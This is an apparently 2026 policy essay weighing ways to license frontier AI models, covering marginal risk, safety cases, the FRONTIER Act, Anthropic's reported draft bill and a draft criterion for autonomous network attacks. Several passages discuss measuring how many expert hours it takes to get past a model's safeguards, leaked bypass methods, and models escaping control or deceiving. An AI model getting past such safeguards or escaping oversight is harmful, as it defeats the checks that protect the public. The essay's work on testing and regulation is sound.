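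Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI safety is not a model property*, arguing that a regulator cannot judge a model's safety without knowing where and how people will use it. A phishing email looks like any other email. The harm is in the attachment or website, which the model is not given, so a model that could not help phishers would have to be unable to write emails. Someone trying to grow a pathogen would likewise ask mostly ordinary questions about biology. Narayanan and Kapoor still want outsiders to test models, but to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can prepare.

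Narayanan and Kapoor made that argument in 2024, and it fits some dangers better than others. When a model writes one email, a person does the rest of the attack. An agent that scans a network, writes the attack code and steals the files has much of the context that a chatbot lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say testers should watch for automation of a whole attack. A limit on complete attacks is therefore easier to defend than a limit on answers to questions about hacking.

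Even a well-chosen limit, if it stayed fixed, would eventually exclude every new model, including those that defenders need.

### A limit on how easily safeguards fail

A regulator could instead allow a capable model if its safeguards are hard to get past. The rule might require the safeguards to withstand a set number of hours of expert attack, which would come closer to measuring what an ordinary criminal could get from the product. *ai safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it.

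Narayanan and Kapoor's phisher would not have to defeat any safeguards, so this kind of rule would miss him. But they point out that a company hosting a closed model can review hundreds of past requests from one account, which is easier than judging each request as it arrives. A regulator could also test this monitoring by having staff pose as criminals for several weeks and recording how long the company takes to notice.

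Hours of effort are also a noisy measure. Suppose experts need 200 hours on average to find a way past a model's safeguards, with the same chance of success in each hour. A team with 100 hours would succeed about 39% of the time, and two such teams, equally skilled, would reach opposite verdicts nearly half the time. Using several teams would give a better estimate. If five teams spent 500 hours in total and found three separate methods, the regulator could estimate about 170 hours per method, though still with a wide margin of error.

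The rule would also need to cover what happens after release, because one expert might spend 200 hours finding a method and then post it online, where anyone could copy it in a minute. The developer would have to block published methods within a set time, but this would not be possible for models with downloadable weights.

### No more risk than from existing models

Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to measure marginal risk, the extra danger a new model poses compared with existing models and other technology. In 2024 they and a larger group judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but substantial risk in the creation of sexual images of people without their consent. The judgement about software flaws predates the AI agents of 2026, so a regulator could not rely on it today.

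Guha and colleagues applied the same reasoning to biology. After an MIT group reported that chatbots had given students pointers on starting a pandemic, Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. In the British AI Security Institute's later virus-protocol study, people with AI did much better than people with only the internet. So a regulator has to keep comparing AI with the internet alone, because the result can change within two years.

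A marginal-risk rule is attractive in court, and Anthropic made a marginal-risk argument in June to defend Fable 5. But small increases compound. If each new model may be up to 10% more dangerous than the last, the tenth could be 2.6 times as dangerous as the starting point. Measuring every model against a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, would prevent this.

### A safety case judged by experts

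In a safety case, the developer uses evidence to argue that its model is acceptably safe for a stated use, and experts decide whether the argument is convincing. Belfield points out that nuclear plant operators already have to make such cases. He proposes moving towards them for AI in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs and share test results. Regulators might later require a safety case before training, and use independent tests to decide whether to allow release. If the evidence fell short, they could ask for more tests, further training or stronger safeguards.

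This approach answers much of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because the case can cover the customers, the monitoring and the response to misuse as well as the model. It would also still work if any one test were retired. But developers would struggle to predict the result, and two panels could disagree about the same file.

Broad judgement also makes favouritism easier. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the government held back models in 2026 although "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". A separate Cato commentary (2026) predicts that an approval agency would punish companies that are out of political favour. The August ruling that the Pentagon had wanted to make an example of Anthropic lends some support to that concern. The regulator could reduce the risk by publishing the questions every safety case must answer and its reasons for each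 decision.

Anthropic's framework would require a risk report at least every six months. It also sets a useful test for the public version, whose readers should reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to that of someone who had seen everything. Anthropic's August report might have failed that test because its public estimate of the research speed-up was vaguer than the non-public one.

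### A broad standard of harm

The FRONTIER Act takes the broadest approach. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. He was hoping for a committee hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

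The test in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

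Nobody could apply a test that weighs a model's benefits against its risks with today's evidence. If officials valued a model's benefits at $20 billion and feared an attack that would cost $1 trillion, the model would pass only if the chance of that attack were below 2%. The expected loss would be $1 billion if the chance were one in a thousand, so the model would pass easily, but $50 billion if it were one in twenty, so the model would fail. Officials cannot tell from a hacking or biology score which estimate is right. Two models with the same score could also get different results because one is more useful.

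The Act leaves the measurement to private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. The department would license an applicant only if it found the applicant's proposed benchmarks and methods adequate. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months and cover the developer's internal use of its models as well as public releases. The department could revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved proved inadequately protected or its methods became obsolete.

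Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this system, argues that it avoids fixing one test in law and lets verifiers compete to improve their methods. But if one verifier uses hard practice networks and another uses easy ones, the government again cannot compare their results. Developers may also choose the most lenient verifier. Anthropic acknowledges this risk in its framework and proposes that officials rate evaluators and assign good ones at random. The Act lets the department set minimum requirements for assessments, which could include a common set of tasks.

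A poor assessment would not automatically stop a release. The developer would have to explain how it would address the problem, and the verifier would judge whether that was enough. The government could halt a model only if the model posed an "imminent" catastrophic risk. Fathom wants officials to have stronger tools before that point.

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic was pitching its own bill to lawmakers. The table compares the two, using CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* as the source for Anthropic's draft.

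| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that justifies a halt | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same figures |
| Sources of the harm | Help with weapons, autonomous attacks or crimes, loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Who assesses the developer | Verifiers that the Commerce Department licenses | Evaluators that register with the department |
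| Who can halt a model | The Commerce Secretary, with court review later | A federal judge in Washington, at the department's request |
| Other agencies | Could not restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk | Could not suspend a model |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act within hours, and the company could not normally challenge a provisional order in court. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed, and the Secretary would have to publish it with written reasons. If the department had already published a method for measuring the risk, it would have to apply that method before issuing the final order. This requirement could gradually turn published tests into something like licensing criteria.

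Anthropic's draft protects companies more and would make the government slower to act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's June framework had suggested wider grounds for action, including a missing report or an evaluator who had too little time. One of its options would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency then could not use a government test that found serious danger as grounds for a halt unless the developer or its evaluator agreed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

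Both bills would let the government stop a model in an emergency, but neither would create a licence. A pre-release test score would seldom prove that a disaster was imminent.

### Whether to license now or test first

Guha and colleagues think a licensing agency would struggle even with a good criterion. It would have to hire scarce experts, decide which updates needed a new licence, and catch developers who moved abroad or trained smaller models below the threshold. High costs could keep out small companies, and large ones could lobby for rules that suited them. Guha and colleagues suggest trying regulatory sandboxes first, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

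They also describe a partial answer to the problem of updates. The FDA, which had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024, has begun letting makers describe planned changes in their first application, so that one approval covers both the device and those changes. An AI agency could do the same for small, predictable updates and retest anything outside the plan.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the choice of when to regulate as an evidence dilemma. Rules that come too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting leaves people exposed. The report presents California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, as a way to gather evidence for later policy, because it makes companies disclose how they manage risk. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's proposals for federal rules, which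 it calls a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites. For example, reports have to be comparable before any rule can depend on comparing them.

Advocates of approval reply that companies produce good evidence when they cannot sell without it. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts the drug industry, where companies need the regulator's permission to sell, with a technology industry that treats fines as a budget item. The early drug files support the advocates' claim only in part, because companies needed clearance then too and still submitted poor studies until the FDA could demand better ones.

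The government may still block some models if Congress postpones licensing legislation. The Institute for Law & AI describes the June order against Anthropic as a "de facto licensing regime" and argues that the order makes legislation urgent. Collecting evidence before passing a licensing law is still reasonable if Congress limits ad hoc refusals to approve models in the meantime and asks for the right evidence.

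### A draft criterion for cyberattacks

Hacking is the best place to try writing a criterion, because software can check whether an attack worked. A first draft might read:

*No developer may release a frontier model that, with its safeguards switched off, takes control of more than 10 of 40 practice company networks. A government laboratory will give the model ten attempts at each network, using the laboratory's standard software and no human help. A developer may reapply after changing the model.*

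This has all five parts, but it would not work well.

**Comparability.** The laboratory's software might suit one model and handicap another, as the two set-ups for ARC-AGI-3 did. The laboratory should therefore also run the developer's own software and use the higher score. The draft does not say whether one success in ten attempts is enough. It should be, because an attacker needs to get in only once. Ten attempts may still be too few, since a model with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, but a 63% chance in a hundred. Real networks also have alarms that can expose clumsy, repeated attacks, so the practice networks need defences that end an attempt when they detect it.

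Forty networks are also too few to separate models near the limit, since scores between 12.5% and 37.5% would be uncertain. With 200 networks and a limit of 50, the uncertain range would narrow to between 19% and 31%, or 38 to 62 networks. Building 200 realistic networks would be expensive, and some would have to be small.

**Changing tests.** If the practice networks were about as hard as CAISI's hacking challenges, the draft would keep GPT-5.5 off the market, and probably its successors too. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download, would also score above the limit. Refusing to license a hosted model that did slightly worse than DeepSeek would protect nobody, since a criminal could use DeepSeek instead.

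The agency could solve both problems by using the strongest downloadable model as the reference. It would run each new edition of the test on that model and publish that model's score as the limit. A model that scored higher could be licensed only if it passed a test of its safeguards. Developers could not release the weights of a model above the limit, so only releases outside the agency's control could raise the limit.

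**Secrecy.** If the NSA built the networks around flaws that only it knew about, it could not show a developer why its model had failed. The laboratory could use flaws that software makers had already disclosed and patched, choosing those disclosed after the model's training ended so that the model could not have memorised them. It would keep the networks secret while they were in use, lend developers a practice set and publish the networks once it retired them. This test would not measure how well a model finds unknown flaws. The NSA could test that separately, and a worrying result could mean that the model had to take the safeguards test, but would not decide whether it got a licence.

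**Judicial review.** A court could strike down the first draft because the agency ignored safeguards, an obvious alternative to refusal. The revised limit is easier to explain, since a model below it adds little to what criminals can already download. A model above it only has to pass another test, so the agency needs less proof of danger at that stage, though it still needs proof if it refuses a licence because the safeguards failed.

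| Part | Revised criterion |
|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Practice networks taken over without human help; expert hours needed to get past the safeguards |
| Method | 200 networks with working defences, ten attempts each, in a numbered edition; the better of two set-ups; five teams attack the safeguards |
| Threshold | The score of the strongest downloadable model; then an average of at least 200 expert hours per successful method |
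| Evidence rule | A government laboratory runs the test and a second one repeats results near the limit; uncertain results lead to the safeguards test |
| Consequence | Below the limit, a licence. Above it, a licence for hosted use only if the safeguards pass and the developer monitors misuse. Otherwise, refusal until a retest |

The 200 hours is the weakest part of the criterion. Experts can measure the effort, as the British institute has done, but that does not show how much effort would stop a criminal gang. The agency could begin by requiring safeguards at least as strong as those on comparable models already on sale. That would be workable, but it would not help if the whole industry's safeguards were too weak. The criterion also covers only release, so Congress would have to extend it to internal use, as the FRONTIER Act does with its assessments.

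### What an access-only law would have to collect

An access-only mandate could produce much of the missing evidence, but only if the law or the agency required the right records from the start. The table compares S. 2938 with five requirements.

| Record | What the law should require | What S. 2938 would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Common test core | Every model takes the same core tasks, and new editions overlap with old ones | "Standardized" tests, whose continuity would depend on officials |
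| Stored model versions | The agency keeps each tested model's weights, software and settings in working order | Power to obtain the weights; keeping them would be up to the department |
| Uniform reports | The same form for every model, with results for each attempt and the uncertainty | A formal report to the developer, in no fixed form |
| Follow-up on real incidents | Developers report misuse and escapes, and the agency links each case to a model's test results | A general power to request material, but no incident-reporting system |
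| Findings by class | Yearly publication of results for groups of similar models | Reports to Congress, but no duty to publish |

Officials could do much of the first three under the bill as written, but that work might not continue for seven years through changes of leadership. Congress should therefore write all three into the law and name an agency to take over the stored models if the programme expires.

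Incident reporting needs the most work, and the FRONTIER Act shows how easily a law can cover the wrong cases. It would make developers report stolen weights, loss of control, dangerous deception and harm from a catastrophic risk within 72 hours. But a developer would probably not have to report a criminal's use of its model to shut down a hospital's computers if the damage were $5 million, far below the $1 billion threshold. Regulators need those smaller cases most. None of the recent AI incidents mentioned in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* caused mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage, so a register of catastrophes alone might stay empty for years.

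The agency would also have to record how widely people used each model. In an invented example, models above the cyber limit were used in 30 confirmed attacks and had 300 million users, while models below it were used in 10 attacks and had 50 million users. The more capable models were used in three times as many attacks, but at half the rate, 0.1 per million users compared with 0.2. Even that lower rate might not show that they were safer, because criminals may prefer one group of models or be easier to catch with another. Investigators would have to establish what the model contributed to each attack, and whether the attacker could have managed without it. Company logs would help with hosted models, but no company would have logs for a model running on a criminal's own computer.

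Under an access-only mandate, the government cannot refuse a model with bad scores, so officials can see what happens after it goes on sale. This is an advantage over licensing, because a licensing agency never learns whether the models it refused would have caused harm, just as a bank never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans. The public bears the risk when these models are sold, which is a good reason to collect the results properly.

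### What regulators could write now

Rules about evidence could come first, because they do not depend on knowing how dangerous a score is. Anthropic's framework lists several failures that could justify action, such as a missing report, an evaluator with a conflict of interest, or too little time or access for a proper evaluation. A law could bar release until the developer fixed them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American state bills and foreign laws already overlap here, repeatedly calling for safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessments. Congress did something similar for chemicals in 2016 by making missing information a reason for restrictions.

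Regulators could also write limits that trigger further checks. They could use the cyber limit, once somebody has built the networks, and a test of whether a model reveals sensitive nuclear information. They could also require a model's safeguards to match those of comparable models, although several teams would have to measure the safeguards.

Setting limits that justify refusing a license outright takes more evidence. For hacking, a regulator would have to connect a model's scores on practice networks, and the hours testers need to get past its safeguards, with real attacks. The published results from CAISI and its British counterpart do not do this, but attacks are frequent enough that a few years of good incident reports could help establish the connection. For loss of control, testers first have to settle what to measure. The FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits with catastrophic risk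 would need probability estimates that no current test provides.

A regulator cannot wait for biological attacks to provide enough data. It would have to rely on controlled studies that test whether people who write a protocol can carry it out in the laboratory, using a harmless substitute for the virus. If many of those who wrote a good protocol with AI could also carry it out, the British study's cut-off would begin to look like a licensing threshold.
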